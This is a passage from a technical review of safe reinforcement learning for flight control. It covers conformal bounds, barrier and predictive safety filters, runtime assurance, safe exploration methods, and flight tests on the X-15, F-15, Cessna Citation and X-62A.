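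The argument requires the old and new errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Ice breaks this condition because the new error is likely to be among the largest. If the errors are normally distributed and ice doubles them all, the same 3 m/s bound covers only 59 per cent of flights. Errors from successive seconds of a flight can break the condition even without a fault, because one gust affects several of them.

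Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) show how this applies to aircraft in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. In their simulation, a pilot flies an aircraft whose exact characteristics are unknown and pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The monitor must give a warning at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. It uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then checks whether the prediction is closer to known unsafe cases or to safe ones.

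The designer chooses what fraction of unsafe flights the monitor may miss. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the actual fraction stayed below the chosen limit. But the guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is a random draw from the simulated range of characteristics, so it does not cover an aircraft with a fault that the simulation left out. The number of unsafe flights in the data also limits how low the guaranteed miss rate can be. Feldman and colleagues used 50, so their guaranteed rate could not be below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would take about a million unsafe simulated flights.

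If the designer knows how conditions will change, one way to deal with the shift is to give more weight to past data that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these weights are hard to calculate when the state has many variables. Another way is to widen the bound in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a version that keeps its guarantee as long as the shift stays within an assumed limit, but the designer has to choose that limit before knowing how much ice will form.

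The third approach, *adaptive* conformal prediction, adjusts the bound during operation. Let α be the miss rate the designer wants and αₜ the rate the method uses at step t. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the bound and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ gives a wider bound. With α = 0.10 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. If αₜ starts at 0.10, three misses in a row take it to −0.035. By convention the bound is then infinite, and it stays infinite for eight steps. An infinite bound is never wrong, but it gives the controller no help in choosing between actions.

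Lin and colleagues cite a proof that the average miss rate approaches α in the long run, however the data change. With the numbers above, the average miss rate after T steps differs from 10 per cent by at most 19/T. It must therefore be below 12 per cent after 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, but could still be as high as 29 per cent after 100 steps. The proof does not rule out misses clustering in the seconds after a control jams, when an accurate bound matters most. The method also can detect each miss only once the true value arrives, typically a step later, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes.

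In Lin and colleagues' two case studies on predicting race car collisions, the adaptive method achieved its guarantee where other methods did not. On its own, it did so by widening its bounds, which produces more false alarms. They reduced the false alarms by also updating the predictor as conditions changed. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the adaptive rule to a learned model's prediction errors, so that the safety check becomes more pessimistic when the model's predictions start to worsen. An aircraft could use the same signal to fly more cautiously as ice builds up, provided the ice affects the model's predictions before it affects the aircraft's ability to recover.

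## How can exploration be kept safe when the measure is wrong?

A learning controller may rate a dive as predictable, or keep flying through ice because its estimates don't show that the aircraft has changed. Engineers can keep such mistakes from causing accidents by restricting the commands that reach the control surfaces, regardless of the learner's estimates. The restriction usually depends on a model of the aircraft, a bound on the wind or a backup controller, and protects the aircraft only as long as these are sound.

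### A barrier around the safe states

A *safety filter* checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it when it could lead out of a safe set. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, which Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, describe as a function that gives each state a single number and changes sign where the unsafe region begins. If B is that number, positive in safe states, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

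dB/dt ≥ −κB

where κ is a positive constant chosen by the designer. Far from the boundary, B may fall quickly. At the boundary B is zero, so it may not fall at all.

For example, an aircraft might have to stay above 2,900 metres. B is its altitude minus 2,900, κ is 0.1 per second, and for now the learner commands vertical speed directly. The inequality then limits the descent rate to a tenth of the margin B per second. The filter passes the permitted command closest to the one the learner proposed.

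| Altitude | Margin B | Fastest permitted descent | Learner's command | Command passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 100 m | 10 m/s | Descend at 6 m/s | Descend at 6 m/s |
| 2,950 m | 50 m | 5 m/s | Descend at 6 m/s | Descend at 5 m/s |
| 2,910 m | 10 m | 1 m/s | Descend at 6 m/s | Descend at 1 m/s |
| 2,900 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Descend at 6 m/s | Fly level |

However often the learner asks to descend, the margin shrinks by about a tenth each second and never reaches zero.

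A real elevator cannot change vertical speed instantly, so the barrier must also account for the height the aircraft loses while levelling off. At 2,980 metres and a descent of 20 m/s, the simple margin is still 80 metres. But if the aircraft can slow its descent by at most 2 m/s each second, levelling off takes 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres, and the aircraft will cross the floor whatever the filter does. Subtracting this stopping distance from the margin gives B = −20, which marks the state as unsafe. To calculate the stopping distance, the designer has to know how hard the aircraft can pull up.

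The inequality also assumes that the effect of the wind is known. In the simple version, if the designer leaves out a steady downdraught of 3 m/s, the aircraft settles 30 metres below the floor, where the filter commands a climb of 3 m/s. Allowing for a 3 m/s downdraught protects the floor, but the learner can no longer command level flight below 2,930 metres. If the real downdraught is 5 m/s, the aircraft settles 20 metres below the floor. The violation is proportional to the amount by which the wind exceeds its assumed bound, whereas an error in the pull-up can leave the aircraft unable to stay above the floor.

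### Planning the escape before acting

A barrier function has to cover every combination of speed, attitude and altitude in one formula, which is hard to find for a whole aircraft. A predictive filter instead searches for an escape at every step. Gronauer and colleagues build on a version that works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. Using a model, the filter looks for a short sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposal. The sequence must respect all limits and end in a *terminal set*, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe from then on.
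3. If the filter finds such a sequence, the system carries out the first action, and the filter stores the rest.
4. If it finds none, the system follows the sequence stored at the previous step.

Suppose the aircraft is at 2,990 metres, descending at 16 m/s, and the learner proposes continuing for another second. That would bring it to 2,974 metres. A pull-up from there loses 64 metres and ends in level flight at 2,910, so the filter accepts. A second later the learner proposes the same again, but the pull-up would now end at 2,894 metres, which is too low. The filter has to choose a gentler action, and it always has one available because the pull-up it stored a second earlier still ends at 2,910.

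Because gusts can push an aircraft off a single predicted path, *reachability analysis* calculates every state the aircraft could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds. Jeremy Gillula presented one method that uses it, Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, in a seminar at the GRASP Lab. In this method, a reachability-based controller wraps the learner's commands and is meant to guarantee safety against the worst disturbance. Hadjiloizou and colleagues point out that the most general form of the calculation works only for systems with few state variables. Faster methods approximate the reachable set with simple shapes such as ellipsoids.

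The designer still has to choose the bounds. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) notes that tight constraints can hurt performance, but looser ones learned from data may fail to keep the system safe if they are inaccurate. Its method learns the unknown part of the system's motion and checks the learned model in real time against what the system actually does. In tests that included a real quadrotor, the method kept the system safe where existing approaches failed to.

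### Letting an ensemble supply the model

Gronauer and colleagues extend the predictive filter to systems without an accurate model. They train several neural networks on recorded motion, and each network predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The filter carries this uncertainty forward as a chain of ellipsoids, or *tube*, around the planned path. The tube would soon grow too wide to be useful without corrections, so the plan includes feedback that steers the system back toward the path.

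The filter accepts a plan only if every network's tube stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set. This makes the ensemble disagreement described earlier a constraint rather than only a warning, and it accounts for where the predictions lead as well as how far they differ.

The networks start with data collected by a safe but low-performing controller. Gronauer and colleagues report significantly fewer constraint violations than comparable reinforcement learning methods. They reached zero violations only when they also supplied a rough model of the system, so the learned models reduced the need for prior knowledge but did not remove it.

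The method assumes that the tubes contain the real path and that the backup controller keeps the system safe from every state in the terminal set. A jammed elevator can violate both assumptions. If every network's predictions leave out the jam, the method can accept a plan that needs a pull-up. The stored escape relies on the same elevator, so it fails too.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

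In *runtime assurance*, a trusted monitor switches control from the untrusted controller to a trusted backup when the aircraft approaches its limits, without altering the learner's individual commands. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this design because formally verifying an opaque autopilot is often prohibitively expensive. The backup can be much simpler than the autopilot because it only has to reach safety. In their experiments with a simulated hexarotor, a six-rotor drone, the backup cuts the thrust and opens a parachute.

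The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Switching early opens the parachute on some flights that would have ended well, but waiting risks opening it too late. Lazarus and colleagues train the monitor itself by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for leaving the safety envelope and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute works and discounting is negligible, opening it gives a higher expected reward once the chance of leaving the envelope without it exceeds α (20 per cent when α = 0.2).

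The monitor uses a weighted sum of features such as velocity, wind and the distance to the edge of the permitted area, because a deep network would be as hard to verify as the autopilot. In experiments, it consistently outperformed a monitor that engineers designed by hand.

Lazarus and colleagues rejected ordinary ε-greedy exploration for training the monitor, even though the training took place in a simulator, because the parachute cannot be repacked in flight and a single random deployment would end the training flight. If the monitor chose at random between deploying and not deploying on 1 per cent of steps, only about one flight in 150 would get through 1,000 steps without an accidental deployment.

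The monitor must also switch early enough for the backup to work. The aircraft in the earlier example is descending at 20 m/s and can pull up at 2 m/s². If detection and handover take half a second, it loses 10 metres before the pull-up starts and another 100 metres during it, so the monitor must switch at least 110 metres above the floor. If ice halves the pull-up, the aircraft still has 100 metres left after the handover but needs 200 to level off, so it crosses the floor while descending at 14 m/s. This happens even though the backup controller is sound and the monitor switches at the intended height, because the designer calculated that height for an aircraft without ice.

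### Exploring with a known way back

These designs need a backup before learning starts. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2015) developed SHERPA (Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm), which looks for one during exploration instead.

Before the controller acts, SHERPA predicts the range of possible next states from a model that gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound. It then searches for a backup, a short series of commands that would bring the system close to a state it has already visited. If the search finds none, the controller rejects the action. SHERPA assumes that sensors warn of a fatal state, such as a collision, within a known distance.

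Warnings alone would come too late because some states that are not themselves fatal lead to a fatal one whatever the controller does. For example, a drone two metres from a wall may be moving too fast to stop. The controller avoids these states by staying close to states from which the flight has already continued safely. Moldovan and Abbeel's method also requires a way back, but SHERPA plans only a short time ahead and does not need probabilities for the possible models.

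In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) report that SHERPA avoided dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation. For systems with more complex motion, where SHERPA is not sufficient, they add OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics to choose among commands. They applied it to altitude control of a simulated aircraft.

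Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) give detailed results for metrics of this kind in a separate paper, *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*. They score every candidate command instead of searching for a backup. Their *operative* metric favours states that the aircraft has visited or its sensors have cleared, and heavily penalises states near a warning. Their *proximity* metric favours states close to one the aircraft has visited.

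In the first test, a quadrotor flew in a room 10 metres square, with a warning 2.5 metres from each wall. In the second, an aircraft had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude without stalling, while its elevator strength could differ from nominal by up to 5 per cent.

| Rule for choosing commands | Quadrotor: runs completed | Quadrotor: average flight (limit 150 s) | Aircraft: runs completed | Aircraft: average flight (limit 60 s) |
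|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not reported | 10 s | Not reported | 6 s |
| Operative metric | 100% | 150 s | 15.7% | 15 s |
| Proximity metric | 44% | 80 s | 22% | 35 s |

Both metrics lengthened the flights, but most runs on the aircraft still failed. The elevator changes the pitch rate, which changes the angle of attack, then the flight path and only then the altitude. The controller looked at most half a second ahead. In a 4-degree descent at 300 feet per second, the aircraft loses only about 10 feet in that time, so every prediction looked safe until the aircraft was close to the limit. By then every predicted outcome was unsafe, and the controller fell back on random commands. Looking further ahead is not a simple fix, because the predicted range of states widens with each step until it is of little use.

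These failures occurred with the true elevator strength inside the assumed range. The method also assumes that the bounds on the motion do not change with time, so a loss of half the elevator's effect would make its predictions wrong as well as short-sighted. In *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics*, De Buysscher (2021) later used SHERPA as a safety filter in simulations of connected masses and springs, where the system re-estimated its model's uncertainty during learning. That removes the need for fixed bounds, but the estimates still have to be right when the filter uses them.

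### Giving the learner only safe choices

The quadcopter learner in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* needs no filter because it chooses only among 81 control laws that the designers certified in advance. Each law turns the current tracking errors into motor commands, and the laws differ in how strongly they correct those errors. If the model is exact, no sequence of choices can take the aircraft out of the safe set.

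Switching between control laws can drive a system away from its target even if each law is stable on its own. Suppose one law has the Lyapunov function x² + 4y² and another has 4x² + y². From (0, 1), the first law can move the system to (1.9, 0), since its function falls from 4 to 3.61. The second can then move it to (0, 3.6), since its function falls from 14.4 to 13. The system is then 3.6 times as far from the target as when it started.

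The remedy is a single Lyapunov function that falls under every law. The paper uses V = zᵀPz, where z lists 14 errors in position, velocity, acceleration, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), yaw and yaw rate. The designers must find one positive definite matrix P that satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q

for every law i. Here Aᵢ describes how the errors evolve under that law, and Q is another positive definite matrix, which sets how fast V has to fall.

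Abrupt changes in the planned path can still push V upward, so the proof also needs a limit on how abrupt they are. In simplified form, V changes at a rate of at most −aV + b, where b is the largest upward push from the path. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, V cannot rise past 2. If every state with V up to 2.2 meets the limits on the errors, the aircraft can start anywhere in that set and stay there. But if b grows to 1.5, V can rise toward 3 and the guarantee no longer holds.

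The proof covers every order of switching, including the random ones produced by ε-greedy exploration. An inaccurate Q value, or a wrong C if the learner used one, could make the aircraft follow its path less closely but could not take it out of the set.

The tests simulated a 1.5-kilogram quadcopter moving just over a metre to a new hover point. To check the proof near the edge of the safe set, the researchers ran 700 simulations from states at 5 to 90 per cent of the permitted V, using a fixed control law, five trained learners and random switching. All 700 stayed inside the safe set. In the main test, learning reduced the average hover error by 18 per cent compared with the fixed law, from 13.3 to 10.9 millimetres.

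They also trained a learner on a second library of 81 laws. Each law was stable on its own, but the designers could not find a single P for all of them. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed within physical limits on altitude, sideways distance and tilt.

| Condition | Fixed law | Learner, shared certificate | Learner, no shared certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 100 | 100 | 100 |
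| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Delay, wind, noise and wrong model together | 100 | 100 | 0 |

None of the three controllers stayed safe when the delay reached 100 ms. The proof assumes no delay, so support for the good results at 60 ms comes only from experiments, and the proof can't be used to predict the delay at which they stop. The proof also assumes that the mass and motor response are known exactly and that the motors never reach their limits.

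The gap between the two learners is weaker evidence for the shared certificate than it looks, because the second library had a wider range of correction strengths, including more aggressive laws, which tend to perform badly under delay. A fair test would compare libraries of similar aggressiveness.

### Measuring the cost of caution

These safeguards can make exploration too cautious. An engineer who allows for the strongest possible gust may leave the learner almost nothing to try. Hadjiloizou and colleagues measured this effect by flying a drone through a canyon built in a laboratory. The canyon narrowed along the route, and air reflected from its walls disturbed the drone more and more.

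Their filter approves an action only if every state the drone could reach in the next few steps is clear of obstacles and the drone can return to its current state from each one. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over for that step.

The result depends heavily on the assumed disturbance. If the air might accelerate the drone sideways at up to 2 m/s², it could drift 25 centimetres in half a second, and the filter would reject even hovering 15 centimetres from a wall. With a bound of 0.5 m/s², the possible drift is 6 centimetres, and the filter would allow the hover.

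One version of the filter used fixed worst-case bounds on the disturbance, while the other learned its bounds during the flight. After each step, the learning version subtracted its model's predicted state from the measured state and treated the difference as the disturbance. A simple regression on recent states, commands and disturbances then predicted the disturbance's mean and standard deviation for the next few steps, and the filter set its bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean.

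Each version made five flights. Averaged over the parts of the canyon the drone visited, the fixed, worst-case bounds allowed 25 per cent of the learner's actions and the refined bounds allowed 63 per cent. Better knowledge of the air therefore accounted for more than half of the actions allowed under the refined bounds.

Disturbances can also exceed the bounds the filter is given. If those bounds are set at three standard deviations and disturbances are normally distributed, about 0.27 per cent will fall outside them. At 50 steps a second, that is about one every seven seconds on each axis. A single excursion rarely matters, because the filter assumes the worst disturbance within its bounds at every step. But a strong gust could carry the drone 25 centimetres when the filter had allowed for 6. Hadjiloizou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not natively handle an abrupt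 push, such as a person knocking the drone.

The method also assumes that its backup, a conventional controller, will work. The second check shows that some series of commands can bring the drone back, but not that this controller will find it. The team designed the controller for a simplified model without disturbances and relied on it behaving well in practice.

The percentages measure how freely the learner could act, not how well it flew. The learner in this experiment was trained to imitate the backup controller, so it could not discover anything better, and the team leaves the effect on performance to future work. The certified quadcopter gives a more direct comparison. In the modelled conditions, its learner hovered with an average error of 10.7 millimetres, against 12.1 for the learner with the wider library and no shared certificate. The restriction did not visibly worsen hovering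 there, though a gentle move to a hover point makes little use of aggressive control. Under other conditions, the certified learner sometimes did worse than the fixed law. In a 2 m/s wind, it met its arrival deadline in 82 per cent of runs, while the fixed law always did.

Caution limited exploration in Mannucci and colleagues' quadrotor test. With the proximity metric, the drone sometimes settled into a constant turn for the rest of the flight, because circling kept it close to states it had already visited. It was safe but had stopped learning about the room. By contrast, Moldovan and Abbeel's rover learned least when it had no safety requirement. A safeguard reduces exploration when it rejects harmless actions and increases it when it prevents a failure that would have ended the trial.

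Replacing an action can also distort learning. Suppose the learner proposes a hard push on the elevator and the filter substitutes a gentle one. If the learner credits the result to the hard push, Q rises for an action the aircraft never took. The TD error is also small, so C scores the hard push as predictable. Hadjiloizou and colleagues avoid this by skipping the training step whenever the backup acts, but the learner gets no training from the moments closest to the limits. They warn that penalising each rejected proposal, as other methods do, can discourage the learner from exploring some states and actions at all.

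Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) move most of the exploration out of the real system and into a Gaussian-process model of it. In the real system, a backup policy takes over when the model predicts a violation, and they prove a lower bound on the safety of this shielded system. The data gathered under this protection improve the model, and the learner then practises inside it without restriction. It can try a stall there repeatedly, but it can learn only what the model captures about stalling, and the protected flights supply little data on that.

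## What have tests of learning flight controllers shown?

Some controllers keep learning while they fly. Others learn beforehand, usually in a simulator, and fly as *frozen models*, whose parameters no longer change. Only flights with controllers that are still learning test whether learning in the air is safe. The table lists four sets of flights on crewed aircraft.

| Aircraft | Years | What changed in the air | Who could take over |
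|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 | 1961–1967 | Strength of the control response, under a fixed rule | Pilot already flying |
| F-15 | 2006–2008 | Corrections from a neural network | Pilot already flying |
| Cessna Citation | 2022–2023 | Model of the aircraft and policy, both learned from nothing | Pilots, or an engineer at a laptop |
| X-62A | 2022–2023 | Nothing | Safety pilots |

### The X-15 and the F-15

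*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) traces self-learning flight control back to tests on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space and glided back. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a very strong effect in the dense air lower down, so no single *gain* (how far the surfaces move in response to a given error) suited both. On the third X-15, a Honeywell system called the MH-96 adjusted the gain without exploring or learning from a reward. It raised the gain until the surfaces began a small, steady oscillation, and lowered it if the oscillation grew.

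That aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams apparently misread an instrument and made the drift worse. The aircraft then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin upside down and diving, but still high enough to recover. By then the MH-96 had begun to oscillate, which stopped it from lowering the pitch gain as the air grew denser. The pitching grew more violent until the airframe failed.

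The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. The MH-96 therefore did not start the accident, but it prevented recovery. It adjusted its gain using only the size of the oscillation, and this method failed in conditions far from normal flight.

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put a neural network on a modified F-15. In the first phase, the system identified a model of the aircraft, but *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that the flight controls did not make full use of such models in the air. The second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, used *dynamic inversion*, which calculates the control surface movements that should produce the motion the pilot wants. A network learned during flight to correct for differences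 between the model and the aircraft.

In one set of tests, the engineers simulated a tail surface frozen in position. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilot tended to set off oscillations in roll. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) names the complexity of the design and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions as two serious concerns from the programme. An adaptive controller is supposed to help in those conditions. In 2009 NASA started another project to look for simpler adaptive methods that engineers could verify.

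### Learning from a model identified in flight

Incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP) reduces trial and error by learning a simple model of the aircraft as it flies. Over a very short time, even complicated motion is close to linear, so the controller can approximate the next change in the aircraft's state as

Δxₜ₊₁ ≈ FΔxₜ + GΔuₜ

Δx is the change in the state and Δu the change in the control surfaces. F describes how the current motion continues, and G describes how strongly the surfaces affect it. After each step, the controller compares the predicted change with the measured one and corrects F and G using recursive least squares, a standard fitting method that gradually gives less weight to old data.

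The controller also trains two small neural networks. The *actor* chooses the surface movements. The *critic* estimates λ, the rate at which future cost rises with each state variable, where cost is the negative of reward. The actor then follows the slope

∂c/∂u + γλᵀG

where c is the cost of the current step. Suppose the aircraft is pitching up too slowly, and each extra degree per second would lower the future cost by 4 points, so λ = −4. By convention, a downward elevator deflection is positive. It pushes the nose down, so G is negative, say −0.5 degrees per second for each degree of elevator. With γ = 0.9, and leaving out the first term, the slope is 0.9 × (−4) × (−0.5) = 1.8. Moving the elevator down would raise the cost, so the actor moves it up. It can work this out without trying both directions.

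Some exploration is still necessary, because an elevator that never moves gives no data about G. The sign of G matters most. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Temporal-Smoothed Incremental Heuristic Dynamic Programming for Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System*, point out that a closely related method needs only the correct signs in G to update in the right direction. If the controller in the example estimated G as +0.5, it would push the nose down when it needed to raise it.

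*Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft* (Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen, 2020) tests incremental dual heuristic programming (IDHP) on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. The controller learned during the simulated flight, without earlier training or a model supplied in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a thesis on the same work, reports a near-optimal policy and describes an extra network that makes learning more stable. *A Multi-step and Eligibility Trace Approach to Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming* (2026) extends the method so that each error can correct several steps.

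Learning can still fail during a flight. Feith (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, warns that IDHP offers no safety guarantee because it has to explore. In one of his simulated height-tracking runs with a high learning rate, the updates grew out of control and the elevator swung to a large deflection. A version with a safety layer, whose corrections also trained the actor, completed the task at the same learning rate. This shows that the layer can prevent the failure, but one pair of runs is too few to tell how often it does.

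### Faults that were absent from training

A frozen policy can also cope with some faults. *Soft actor-critic* is a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards varied actions during training so that the learner explores widely. After training, it uses the average action. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) applied it to a simulated jet. The undamaged aircraft flew a climbing turn at 40 degrees of bank with an average tracking error of 2.64 per cent. Without further learning, the controller also completed the turn with a jammed rudder, with ailerons that had lost 70 per cent of their effect, with ice, and with the centre of gravity too far back.

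This is possible because an aileron with 30 per cent of its normal effect still rolls the aircraft in the right direction, so a policy that reacts to the remaining error can command more deflection. Commanding more deflection would not help if the aileron worked backwards. *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Homola, Li and van Kampen, 2025) describes the method's training as inconsistent, with a low rate of convergence, so repeating a successful training run may not produce another good controller.

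Teirlinck and van Kampen combined the two approaches on the simulated Citation, using soft actor-critic to train a policy in advance and IDHP to adjust it in flight. The in-flight adjustment improved tracking modestly over soft actor-critic alone, by 0.74 per cent in normal flight and 5.46 per cent after a longitudinal failure.

Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, built a similar hybrid. He judges that the controller strongly mitigated the effects of a shifted centre of gravity, restricted aileron travel and weakened ailerons, but only partly mitigated those of a weakened elevator.

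Homola and colleagues tested whether a learner should prefer predictable actions. Their algorithm learns the distribution of possible total rewards instead of only the average, and uses the spread to measure uncertainty. This measure covers a longer period into the future than Gehring and Precup's original one. On a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, favouring actions with low uncertainty markedly improved both learning and the safety of exploration. It also improved tracking after faults and in unfamiliar flight conditions.

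However, favouring uncertain actions produced policies that were more resilient to disturbances in unexpected conditions, though it could slow learning. For fixed-wing flight, the experiment is still more direct evidence for steering toward predictable actions than the older helicopter simulation is, but all the exploration took place in a simulator.

### Learning from scratch in a real Citation

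In November 2022 and August 2023, Konatala and colleagues tested online learning in flight on a real Citation that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research. They believe these were the first flights on an aircraft of this class in which an automatic controller used reinforcement learning to learn in the air.

The controller used the same kind of local model as IDHP but had no actor network. Instead, it represented future cost as a quadratic function of the state and calculated the best surface movement directly from a formula. It had to follow a computer-generated pitch rate or roll rate, one axis at a time. After each trial, the team erased everything the controller had learned.

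Each trial began with 20 to 25 seconds of preset control-surface movements to identify the model. Later, the controller added a small sine wave to its commands to keep the data informative. This is a limited form of in-flight exploration because the designers fixed the extra movement in advance. The flights do not test whether a controller can use temporal-difference error, or any other measure of uncertainty, to choose safe actions to explore.

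The team tested two ways of learning. In the *sequential* approach, the controller first learned a model and froze it, then trained a policy and froze it, and then tried to follow the commands. In the *continuous* approach, it kept updating the model and the policy after the opening movements.

| Approach | Axis | Trials | Trials that failed the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Pitch | 7 | 2 |
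| Sequential | Roll | 3 | 3 |
| Continuous | Pitch | 3 | 0 |
| Continuous | Roll | 8 | 0 |

In both failed pitch trials, the controller had estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign and then kept that estimate fixed. If the aircraft needed 1 degree per second more nose-up pitch rate, a command based on the wrong sign would produce 1 degree per second less, doubling the error, and the next correction would double it again. The actual response was more complicated, but the controller did first command the aircraft in the wrong direction, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of normal flight.

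The roll failures happened because the controller needed time to learn. A slightly banked aircraft tends to drift further from level flight unless something corrects it. In the first two roll trials, the opening movements pushed the aircraft to one side, and it left level flight before the controller had learned enough. The team then used more symmetrical movements and shortened the training. On the next attempt, the aircraft stayed level at first, but the controller froze its policy too early and later steered the aircraft away from level flight.

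Continuous learning avoided such freezing errors, and the controller could compensate even when its estimates of the surfaces' effects were poor. The comparison unfairly favours continuous learning, though, because the team ran all of those trials after learning from the earlier ones. The standard for success was also lenient, since the first trial counted as meeting the specification despite an oscillating response. However, the team calls the third trial its first success.

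The controller's settings help explain why it could adapt quickly but also make such basic errors. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a nominal forgetting factor of 0.99593 for the pitch model, which updates 1,000 times a second. An observation therefore loses half its weight in about 170 steps, or 0.17 seconds. A model that discounts old data this quickly can follow a change in the aircraft almost at once, but it can also follow sensor noise. The air-data boom, which measured the angle of attack, had an estimated delay of 0.1 seconds, over half of the 0.17 seconds.

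An engineer could engage, disengage or reset the controller from a laptop, while a second laptop showed how well the model's predictions matched the measurements. The second display was a simple version of the prediction-error monitors described earlier. It could reveal a reversed elevator, but only after the elevator had moved. The aircraft also had pilots aboard and kept its ordinary mechanical controls.

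### Did the Citation controller adapt to change?

Five of the August 2023 trials compared four configurations: normal cruise (flown twice), landing gear down, flaps at 15 degrees and flaps at 40 degrees. With the same settings each time, the controller followed roll commands in all five trials, though its response oscillated slightly with the flaps at 40 degrees. The policy it learned in that configuration also differed most from the policy it learned in the first cruise trial.

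But the pilots changed the configuration and trimmed the aircraft before they engaged the controller, which then learned from scratch. The trials show that one method can learn to fly four versions of the aircraft, but not that a controller can handle a change while it is flying the aircraft. An unexpected jam would leave it with a wrong model and no 20-second period to learn a new one.

The claim that the controller needed no prior knowledge also has limits. It received no aircraft model in flight, but the team chose its settings using a validated simulation of the same Citation. The team made one setting, the weight on tracking errors, vary with dynamic pressure because simulated performance had changed too much with speed. To test robustness, the team searched for the worst combination of modelling errors, but it allowed the elevator's effect to vary by only 10 per cent, far less than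 a serious fault could change it.

Konatala and colleagues did not test four of their 15 requirements: behaviour in wind and turbulence, quality of response (such as overshoot), tolerance of engine failure, and handling qualities. The controller also had no direct control over bank or pitch angle. A steady roll-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second would put the bank angle off by 8 degrees after 40 seconds. They report that manoeuvres did end with leftover angles, and propose an outer control loop to remove them.

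### Why learned commands oscillate

Several of the successful Citation trials had elevator oscillations, and a higher weight on tracking error improved the tracking but made the oscillations worse. Li and van Kampen studied a related problem in simulation, with a controller that learned during the flight. An outer part of the controller converted errors in angle of attack into a desired pitch rate, and an inner part moved the elevator to achieve it. When the angle was nearly right, small errors kept changing sign, so the desired pitch rate and the elevator command did too.

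Learning can make this worse by driving the actor toward its largest and smallest commands. The actor uses the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is about 1 per cent of the slope at zero, so further learning hardly changes the policy. The controller then switches between extremes and can no longer easily learn to stop switching.

Li and van Kampen tested two remedies and found both effective in their simulations. The first penalises the squared difference between successive commands. This discourages large jumps, but a jump of 0.2 degrees incurs only a hundredth of the penalty for a jump of 2 degrees. The second, a low-pass filter, removes the small, rapid movements that the penalty barely affects. Filtering normally adds some delay, which can destabilise an aircraft.

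They also let the controller stop learning when recent tracking errors are small and start again when the errors grow. Pausing protects a policy that already works, but learning then resumes when the aircraft is already off course, which may be the most dangerous time to experiment.

### Policies that finished learning before take-off

*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) reports field flights of a small drone controlled by a policy trained in simulation. With no further learning, the policy performed about as well as a standard autopilot. Including realistic control delays and varied aircraft dynamics in the simulator was crucial to transferring the policy to the real drone.

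The best-known example on a crewed aircraft is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Engineers made those changes between flights, so the agents did not explore in the air. Safety pilots could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

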